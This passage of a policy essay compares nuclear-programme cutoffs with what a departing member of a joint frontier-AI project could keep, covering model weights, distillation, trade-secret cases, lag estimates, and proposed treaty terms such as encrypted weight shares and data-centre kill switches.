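An institution has to last long enough to train replacements. If a designer needs five to ten years to learn the work, a programme that closes for a decade loses most of a generation even if no one dies. France's CEA survived the removal of Joliot, its most famous scientist, because it had a budget, laboratories and a plan for civilian power that nobody wanted to cancel. South Korea's small experiments long after 1976 also suggest that a civilian purpose may be the best protection for weapons know-how.

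Skilled people who lack a critical component can only wait for it or build it themselves. China's experience shows how much the timing of a cutoff matters. Its engineers finished the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant years before they had plutonium. Liu and Liu found that, to produce plutonium, they had to solve even the fuel plant's problems on their own. If Moscow had withdrawn in the summer of 1958, before any of the large machines were in the Lanzhou building, China would have had many of the same scientists but no plant for them to finish.

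## Whether frontier AI know-how can be taken back

When the Soviet engineers left, China still had most of the Lanzhou plant. A state that lost its partners in a joint AI project would keep different things. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running a learning program over enormous amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the finished model.

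### Five parts of a frontier AI capability

A developer needs five things to build and use a frontier model, and each has a rough counterpart in a bomb project.

| Part | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Can an ex-partner copy it? | Can a partner withhold it? | Does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished bomb | Yes, exactly, like any file | Yes, if it never hands over a copy | Within months, compared with newer models |
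| Code and data | Drawings and plant records | Yes | Yes | Code quickly, data more slowly |
| Training methods | Reactor physics and separation chemistry | Yes, once someone explains them | Only until others publish or rediscover them | Small improvements do, but the biggest have lasted for years |
| Hands-on skill | Tacit knowledge of designers and plant operators | Only by practice or by learning from people | Only its own future teaching | Yes, without practice |
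| Computing power | Reactors and enrichment plants | No | Yes, by not selling or renting out chips | Over several years, as better chips appear |

Code here means the programs that prepare the data, run the training and deliver the finished model to users. Methods are the ideas behind the code, such as how much data to use for a model of a given size. Hands-on skill is what engineers rely on when a training run starts to fail halfway through for reasons the documentation doesn't cover.

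Computing power is the part of a frontier AI project most like a nuclear plant, since it is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. But a supplier that owns the chips and only rents out their use can cut off a former partner at once, which Moscow could not do with the machines already installed at Lanzhou.

### A finished product that anyone can copy

The weights of a frontier model have no close equivalent in nuclear history. A state that received bomb drawings, as Libya did, still had to make fissile material, whereas a state that holds the weights already has the finished product. It can run as many copies as its chips allow, and it needs far fewer chips to run the model than to train it.

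A test by a US government office shows how little help the new owner of an AI model needs from its maker. On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, downloaded it from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the following month, reports that staff reproduced Z.ai's own results on two tests. One small piece of Z.ai's know-how did matter, because scores on the mathematics questions were 5 to 10 percent lower without a short instruction from the company placed before them. By comparison, the Chinese engineers who inherited the Lanzhou plant had to replace more than 5,000 valves.

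The weights are also easy to move. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Stored at one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, about as much as an ordinary external hard drive holds. Nobody can count hard drives the way inspectors count fuel rods, so an ex-partner's promise to delete its copy would be very hard to check.

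A state with only the weights can use and adapt the model, but it needs the other four parts to train a better one.

### Arguments on both sides

Several features of AI work suggest that a former partner would keep even more know-how than Britain or China did. Digital files cost almost nothing to copy, and developers have published many of their best ideas. In 2017, eight Google researchers openly published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. All eight had left Google by 2023, though one later returned.

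Frontier AI teams can be small, and people often move between them. Los Alamos needed about 3,000 technical staff, while an influential 2022 paper from Google's DeepMind on how to divide computing power between model size and data had 22 authors. One of them, Arthur Mensch, left and co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. By December it had released Mixtral, which SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* credits with creating momentum towards the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. France, by contrast, waited almost three years after Kowarski's return for a reactor that produced practically no power.

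An outsider can also learn from a model without having its weights, through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. A state had no comparable way to learn to make plutonium from another state's bomb.

Other features of frontier AI favour the partner that stays in a project over an ex-partner. Methods improve so fast that an ex-partner's knowledge may soon be of little use. Training a frontier model takes more chips than most states have. The model's owner can also keep the weights on its own machines from the start and let the other partners use the model over a network. Similarly, Australia will receive its submarine fuel sealed inside welded power units.

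### How far behind the followers are

These arguments lead to different predictions about how quickly an outsider can catch up. No state has left a joint frontier AI project, so the closest evidence is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones and how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose owners don't release the weights.

On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months in attacking and defending computer systems. Other estimates vary more widely. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, eight months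 behind. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, the measured lag depends on whether developers could have seen the questions in advance.

| Who trails | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | CAISI | 6 months |
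| GLM-5.2, June 2026, computer attacks | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026, computer attacks | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Open models on public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open models on private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

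p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once and converts ability to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored about 1,260. That gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's overall score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

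DeepSeek's own figures put the lag at only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably closer to the truth, because it chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that nobody outside could have trained for, although an American agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival. Percentage gaps can mislead even more. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of just 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. On tests where both countries' best models answer nearly everything correctly, any gap will look small. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on CAISI's private programming test.

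Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that the gap between Chinese and American models is small. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest American models, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, puts the two only five points apart on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress.

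Yet K3 did much worse on harder practical work. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software weaknesses, K3 never managed the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about 20. The British institute rated open models in general more favourably, putting the best of them four to seven months behind in this field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

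All these lags are short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and Britain tested its first after seven years. SemiAnalysis finds that open models had matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, by December of that year.

The short lag limits what either side can gain from a cutoff. Suppose a state leaves a joint project with a copy of the best current weights but cannot train anything better. After t months its copy is t months old. If the best open-weight model trails the frontier by L months, the state can download that one as soon as it is better, so its lag is

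min(t, L)

With L between four and eight months, the state is never more than eight months behind, even if it trains no models of its own. A state that left without the weights would be L months behind from the first day. Taking the weights therefore gives the state a few months' advantage, which shrinks to nothing by the time t reaches L.

This calculation holds only if someone keeps giving away strong models, and Epoch AI's records list some of Alibaba's Qwen models as available only through a paid API. The measured lags also cover only publicly available models, not stronger ones that companies have not released. Finally, the formula measures a state's position in a race, but many uses, including harmful ones, depend on what a model can do. An old copy can still do everything it could do when it was new, just as Britain's 1952 bomb could have destroyed a city although it was seven years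 out of date.

Most ex-partners would also be in a weaker position than the Chinese companies, which have a large pool of engineers and a big home market. Canada or the Netherlands, for example, could download the same weights but would struggle to train competing models.

### Methods and computing power

How much an ex-partner could do with its remaining know-how depends on whether progress comes from better methods or from more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on a broad knowledge test with the computing power used to train it, its release date and its developer:

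log-odds of score = scale effect + date effect + developer effect + remainder

The date effect captures methods that spread through the whole industry, and the developer effect captures whatever one company does better than the others. Ten times the computing power raised the log-odds by 0.79. The top models' computing power grew about 5,000-fold over the period, enough to multiply the odds by about 19. Shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power, multiplying the odds by only about 2. Scale explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

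Company secrets mattered more for smaller models. Across all 809 models, differences between developers explained about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Microsoft got an estimated 60 times as much out of its chips as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a stronger model as a teacher among these company advantages, so some of what looks like secret know-how may be distillation. They also found that models from a single company differed in efficiency by a factor of about 40, which suggests that even those who hold the secrets cannot apply them reliably.

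The study's data run only to March 2025. It estimates computing power from a model's size and the amount of training text, which leaves out much of the later training that developers now use to improve reasoning, where hands-on skill may count for more.

Better methods and more chips are also hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new techniques to see where past gains had come from. When they removed or replaced one improvement at a time, they found that most saved less than half the computing power, and that several together saved less than their separate effects would predict. Two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023: the move to the transformer, and the better balance between model size and data that Mensch and his colleagues had published.

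The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computing power than the older design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues tested models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. If the extrapolations are right, an ex-partner that remembered every method but had few chips would gain much less from them than the partner it had left.

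In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power needed to discover each of 36 innovations used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A group with only one server of eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, could have discovered half of them. The computing power needed for the more demanding innovations roughly doubled each year.

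Barnett's result is consistent with the other two. Methods often take little computing power to find but a lot to use at full scale, so withholding them achieves little, while withholding chips achieves a good deal. France was in the same position in 1949, when Goldschmidt could separate milligrams of plutonium but it had no plant to produce kilograms. The findings also weaken the claim that methods soon go out of date. Small improvements do, but the two most valuable ones on Gundlach's list date from 2017 and 2022, and both are public.

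### Distillation

If a partner withholds a model's weights but lets others use the model, they can still copy its abilities, mainly through distillation. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) put the total at more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer.

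The reported numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, compared with about 150,000 in the earlier complaint. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also measure traffic, not training data. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot saved at least a portion of the exchanges it relayed, so it may have trained on fewer than the total.

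That same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. They said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but did not estimate how many months it saved. They also listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Epoch AI dates the release of those two models to August and September 2025. Either DeepSeek used them later, for updated versions of its own models, or the list is wrong.

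China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. That is true of the technique, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies used thousands of fake accounts.

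It is much less clear how far distillation explains the short lag. SCSP, which is worried about the practice, concedes that nobody can tell from test scores how much of China's progress came from its own engineering and how much from distillation. Its figures fit poorly with the claim that distillation is the main reason for the short lag. The gap between the two countries fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, and the American agencies say only that the campaigns had begun by late 2024. By November 2025, with the campaigns under way, the gap had widened to about 9. Distillation may have kept it from widening further, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

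The complaints show how hard it is to withhold a service from a determined user. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted to another. French staff at Dimona had similarly lost one employer and found another on the same day. Yet Anthropic saw no attempts on its most restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the public. A partner that gives access to only a few known users can probably protect a model much better than one that sells access to everybody. But it would also be sharing less, and partners in a joint project are known users with good reason to ask the model many questions.

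### Departing staff and trade secrets

Companies also lose know-how when employees leave, and they can sue. Most leading American developers are based in California, where employers cannot legally stop employees from joining a competitor. State law does protect trade secrets, so the cases depend on what the employee took.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that manages them while secretly involved with companies in China. Despite the conviction, other copies of the files may still exist.

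Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily ordered him to give xAI access to his devices and accounts and to stay away from OpenAI's work on generative AI. The order briefly kept a trained person from using what he knew. No former nuclear partner had managed this, and General Groves had thought it possible only by locking people up.

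But xAI did less well when it sued OpenAI itself for hiring away its staff. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had described what its former employees did without showing that OpenAI had acquired or used its secrets. The judge allowed xAI to file a new complaint.

Three cases are too few to show how often such suits succeed. They do suggest that courts can act against copied files, and briefly against a person suspected of copying them, but will not stop a rival from benefiting from general experience. Even these remedies depended on everyone involved being within reach of one country's courts. When engineers go home from a joint project between governments, the partner government has no court that can order their home state to keep them from working.

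### When AI does the research

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Hands-on skill has been the slowest part of know-how to acquire, and models now do a growing share of the work that used to require it. This could either help or hurt a former partner.

A strong model might help a former partner rebuild the skill it had lost, and there is some evidence for the first steps. Anthropic found that Alibaba, besides distilling Claude, had used it to develop training infrastructure and research new model designs. The American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude's programming tool to write, analyse and improve its own software. But both companies already had skilled engineers, so their experience does not show that a beginner could do the same.

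On the other hand, people who leave the work to a model may learn less. The American bomb designers who came to trust computer predictions during the testing pause of 1958 had a milder version of this problem. If the engineers in a joint AI project mostly direct a model that one partner owns, the other partners' engineers could go home with very little practice. They would be worse off than the British scientists of 1946, who had done the work at Los Alamos themselves.

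| Claim | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code at one leading company | Shown by the company's own count |
| Outside developers use a rival's model to help build their own | Reported by Anthropic and American agencies |
| A strong model could replace most of the skill an ex-partner has lost | Inferred |
| Engineers who rely on a model lose skill or never gain it | Inferred, partly from nuclear history |
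| An ex-partner that keeps the weights keeps the model's skill too | Follows from copying, but untested for a whole research programme |

The 90 percent figure also covers only code, not choosing which experiments to run on the available chips or judging whether a surprising result is real. Those are probably the skills that take people longest to learn. A company could have a model write nearly all its code and still depend on a few dozen experienced people.

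If models also take over those decisions, having the weights will matter much more. Unlike a bomb designer's tacit knowledge, a model's skill is stored in its weights, which someone can carry away on a hard drive. A partner that had kept a copy would then lose very little of its skill in a cutoff. One that had only used the model over a network might lose nearly all of it in an afternoon, unless it could switch to a good enough open-weight model.

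Faster research would also mean that each month of delay leaves a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI finds that models trained to reason step by step have raised the frontier by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. If progress sped up from the slower rate to the faster one, a former partner that stayed seven months behind would see the gap grow from about 3.5 points to more than 8.

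## What a departing member would take from a joint AI project

No group of states has yet trained a frontier model together, so there is no example of a state leaving such a project. The closest attempt is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private backers have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Until work starts, the founders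 can still easily decide what a departing member would keep.

### What the proposals imply about leaving

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to test.

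The United States and eight allies would found an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". The Americans would hold 52 percent of the equity, and votes would be proportional to equity. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and would own everything they produced, including the models.

The draft treaty has no clause on leaving, but a state that left would presumably become a non-member and fall under the rules for outsiders. If it had verifiably not trained a large model without permission, and had not attacked a member, it would receive a small share of the profits and could buy access to some of the models. If it trained its own large model, the members would shut it out of all AI-related trade. It would also lose the ability to buy the best chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. A state could therefore leave without losing much, as long as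 it did not try to compete. The draft does not settle what would happen to a departing state's equity or to project data centres on its soil.

The note also proposes a safeguard that the treaty text does not include. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. With nine founders, that means six. A founder that left would take a part it could not use alone, and the other eight could still decrypt the weights. If four left, the remaining five could not decrypt the stored model unless they had issued new parts in time. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might still get a usable copy.

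The founders would all have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project could use these to disable chips inside a country that had left, which is closer to taking back shared technology than anything Britain's or China's former partners could do. But if any one founder could use the switches alone, a departing state could shut down everyone else's data centres.

MacAskill wants these safeguards mainly in case the United States takes over the data centres after reaching AGI. That worry is sensible, because in 1946 the stronger partner shut out the weaker one. But half the computing power would be in the United States, and the possible contractors the note gives as examples (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American-owned. If the Americans left, they would take most of the know-how. The allies might have less practical experience than the British scientists who came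 home from Los Alamos.

The original Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global satellite communications system, was more generous. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members got free access to all its inventions and technical data. Some of that knowledge probably helped members compete with Intelsat without leaving it, through national satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s.

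*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers and policy specialists, proposes a joint project without either superpower. It is aimed at "bridge powers", countries with talent and some computing power but too little to reach the frontier alone. One of the paper's main reasons for a joint project is that foreign suppliers can restrict or end access to their models. It does not discuss what happens if a bridge power leaves the project.

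A member leaving the joint project described in the blueprint would take a lot of know-how. The blueprint calls for partners to share jointly developed knowledge, including industrial secrets, because frontier developers rely more on secrecy than on patents. Scientists would work together at a few central sites. Members would contribute money, computers, data or people, and would probably license the finished models. Whether a departing member also took the weights would depend on whether its licence included a copy, which the blueprint leaves for the founders to decide.

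Members would differ more in the chips they could keep. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with more than a million in the United States. The European Union planned five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. A state that hosted one could leave with substantial computing power, but a neighbour that had contributed only money and engineers could not. Continuing alone would also be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, more than twice EFAI's announced starting funds, though they warn that such projections are unreliable.

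Their proposal also allows different levels of participation, from founding members to research partners. Plans for a European "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, similarly divide members into tiers. Tiers partly serve as an exit clause, because a state that never entered the inner tier has less to take with it when it leaves. But they work only if the outer members accept learning less, and those members probably have the least to lose by leaving.

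Project Tapestry needs exit terms less. AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, started it to let institutions, companies and nations build an open base model together. Participants keep their own data and fully own the models they derive from the shared one. Because the base model is open, a participant that left would lose little except help with the next version, and an organisation that never joined could use the same model. The project makes leaving harmless by giving up control over its results. That loss of control would be hard to accept for a model that could help people build weapons or break into computer systems.

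| Design | Who would own the models | What a departing member would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The organisation | Chips on its soil, if nobody switched them off, and an unusable part of the weights |
| Abecassis and colleagues | For the founders to decide; members would probably hold licences | Shared methods and secrets, its own computers, and any staff who came home |
| Project Tapestry | Everyone could use the base model; participants would own their versions | The base model, its own version and its own data |

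### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI have already negotiated some of the terms that these proposals leave out. Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019 and supplied much of its computing power. In October 2025 they signed a new agreement that set different terms for different kinds of know-how (OpenAI, 2025).

| What Microsoft could use | Until when |
|---|---|
| Models and products, including those made after AGI | Through 2032 |
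| Research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verified AGI, if that came first |

Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. They excluded model weights, model designs and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft's rights to those did not end when its research rights did.

OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its finished models for longer than to the methods behind them. That makes sense if weights go out of date within months and the best methods stay useful for years, because the earlier limit then covers the more durable asset. OpenAI also made that limit depend on progress, so Microsoft could have lost access to new methods just when they became most valuable.

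Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI let it pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's know-how to do this before AGI was reached, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, though these were well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Such limits restrict use, as do the promises attached to exported nuclear technology, but inspectors could check computing power more easily than what an engineer remembers.

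Six months later the companies changed the terms. Microsoft (2026) says its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological progress. The announcement does not mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether the 2030 limit survives. Willison, a programmer who has traced the history of the AGI clause, considers it dead. Earlier documents had tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion, a test the October agreement replaced with the panel. When a clause depends on an event nobody can define, the partners are likely to disagree about whether it has happened.

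Microsoft used its freedom quickly. By June 2026 it was presenting its own frontier models (Sweezy 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), and it released more in November (Dotson 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). But it never left the partnership and remains a major shareholder in OpenAI. It also had its own engineers and data centres before the terms changed, so its speed is weak evidence of how a government would do.

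The time limits are still a useful precedent because they establish in advance which uses will become illegal and when, even though a partner keeps what it has learned. American courts can enforce the limits against both companies. No one would have the same authority over a state that left a joint AI project, so the project would have to rely on something it could still withhold.

### A worked example

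In this example with invented numbers, a joint AI project finishes a new model and three members leave the same day. The project then improves by one point a month on an index of ability, close to the pace Epoch AI measures at the frontier.

To train an equal model, a former member needs a working team, its own code and data, and enough chips. It can prepare all of these at the same time, but training starts only when the last is ready. The delay formula therefore gets one extra term:

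months to match = max(team, code and data, chips) + training

| The member leaves with | Team | Code and data | Chips | Training | Matches the old model after | Project has gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and chips | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 months | 9 points |
| Staff, chips and weights | Not needed | Not needed | 0 | Not needed | 1 month, to install it | 1 point |
| Staff but no chips | 2 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 22 months | 22 points |

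If they had stayed, all three would have had the model from the first day, so the months in the table also show how long leaving delays each of them.

A departing member with a copy of the weights saves eight months. It can also use its first training run to improve the old model, while a member with only staff and chips is still recreating that model.

What the partners should withhold depends on who is leaving. If they had kept part of the code secret, so that rebuilding it took eight months instead of five, the member with staff and chips would need 12 months instead of nine to match the old model. The member without chips would still need 22, because it would be waiting for chips anyway. But if it could rent enough chips within three months, it too would need only 12. A friendly cloud company could remove this bottleneck, whereas nobody could have removed Britain's need for a reactor.

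A lack of trained staff could delay a departing member as much as a lack of chips. Under MacAskill's plan, hired companies would do the development, so a departing government might have chips but hardly any trained people. If it needed two years to build a team, it would match the old model after 28 months, later than the member with no chips. Even a state whose citizens had worked on the project could not be sure of getting them back. Kowarski and Goldschmidt wanted to return to France, but an engineer with a good job at a joint laboratory might prefer to stay.

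All of this assumes the former member cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. If open-weight models trail the project by six months, each of these members can download a model as good as the old one in month six, provided it has or can rent enough chips to run it. The weights would then save only five months, and the staff and chips would matter mainly for training the next model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading states to push to end open-weight releases as models become more dangerous. If the agencies succeed, the longer delays in the table apply again.

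By the time the member with staff and chips matches the old model, the project is nine points ahead. If the member then improves at half the project's speed, it will be 15 points behind a year later.

### Deciding what to share before sharing it

The nuclear cases suggest settling early what a departing member could take, because partners could withhold things far more easily than they could take them back. American officials kept the British out of the plutonium factories from 1943, which probably delayed Britain more than the McMahon Act did. Australia's submarine agreement excludes information on enrichment and reprocessing from the start. A joint AI project could similarly withhold the weights by letting members use the model over a network without giving them a copy. In the worked example, that would delay a departing member with staff and chips by eight months.

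However, secrecy between partners also causes problems. The Soviet advisers who were afraid to answer questions annoyed the Chinese without protecting much. Attlee felt cheated in 1946 partly because Britain had been kept out of plants it believed it had helped to create. Bridge powers want a joint project because they do not want to depend on a model that somebody else controls. They would gain little from a project that left them just as dependent, so one that shares too little may never attract members.

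It is also hard to know in advance which knowledge will matter. When Google published the transformer in 2017, its engineers could hardly have foreseen how much other companies would do with it. The advice therefore works better for weights and chips, whose value is obvious, than for methods. Founders could also consider compartmentalising the work, making members depend on chips the project controls, or vetting staff, but they should agree on any of these before the first engineers arrive.

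### How much a few months are worth

Judging by the nuclear evidence, a joint AI project should expect a cutoff to delay a capable and determined ex-partner but not stop it. The nuclear cutoffs probably delayed Britain and China by about a year each, and Israel by no more than that.

But a few months may matter more in AI than years did for the bomb. Forethought argues that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, because it would give developers time to make their systems safe. Abecassis and colleagues warn that gaps could widen dramatically once models speed up their own development. In the worked example, a project that accelerated to five points a month would gain 45 points, instead of nine, during the nine months its former member spent recreating the old model, and the former member might never catch up.

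The opposite objection is also plausible, since a former member that can download open-weight models may never be more than several months behind the project. Even a large lead improves safety only if the project uses it for safety work, and a project that fears a rival may prefer to go faster.

Which objection is right depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research and whether strong open-weight models keep appearing, neither of which has a nuclear parallel. The historical pattern is a reasonable guide to whether a former member would eventually match the model it left behind, but it helps little in judging whether that would still matter by then.

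### Resolve and leverage after a cutoff

Britain's leaders wanted their own bomb more after the Americans shut them out, and China named its bomb project after the month of the Soviet refusal. Moscow still had leverage in China until the summer of 1960, when it withdrew its specialists and had little left to withhold. A joint AI project that cut a member off completely could likewise leave it with a grievance, trained people and no further reason to keep its promises.

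A departing member might also be able to sell the model's weights. Joliot told the British in 1945 that France would turn to the Soviet Union if the allies excluded it. MacAskill imagines American allies threatening to sell weights to China to win a place in the project, and a state that had just lost its place would have even less reason not to sell them. Unlike a former nuclear partner, which could not have quickly given every country a finished bomb, it could also publish the weights and end the project's advantage over everyone at once.

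South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, gave way because the United States could still withdraw military protection and trade. If an AI project or its members control the supply of chips, they may also keep leverage over a former member for longer than Moscow did over China, because a developer needs new chips every few years to stay near the frontier.

Under MacAskill's draft, a former member could go on trading and buying access to models, but would lose both if it trained a large model of its own. This is better than the Soviet approach because the former member would still have something to lose after each restriction. It is weaker against a state that can buy chips elsewhere, and it would hardly restrain the United States, which designs most of the best chips.

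### A way back in

Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States resumed in 1958, after a 12-year break, and Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with India 34 years after ending the old one. In both cases the cutoff was no longer useful, because the country cut off had learned to manage without help. Founders of a joint AI project could include terms for rejoining in the original agreement, so that neither side had to wait for a shock like the Sputnik launch before resuming cooperation.

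Twelve years would be far too long to wait in AI, because a former member that came back after even two would find different models, different chips and perhaps a staff that had never met its engineers. Any right of return would have to work within months. Under MacAskill's draft, excluding a willing applicant would be a major decision that needs a two-thirds vote. The United States would hold 52 percent of the vote, so it could block a returning state's exclusion but could not impose one alone.

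An easy way back also makes leaving more attractive. A member could go home with what it had learned, build a rival and then return to demand better terms. Britain did roughly this, though not by choice, and its own bombs helped it get a much broader agreement in 1958. A project that rewarded such behaviour would encourage its members to duplicate its work. It could ask a returning state to share what it had developed while away, which would reduce the benefit of leaving, but it would have trouble checking that the state had shared everything.

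Regular renegotiation might do more good than a right of return. Intelsat's founders accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because the Americans promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which gave dissatisfied members a reason to stay and bargain. The new agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent, down from an initial 60.1 percent. MacAskill borrows the idea, but his interim terms could last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came sooner. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their terms after six months. Nine governments could not move that fast, and constant bargaining would distract them from the work, but a review every year or two would give an unhappy member a chance to change the terms before it withdrew its engineers.
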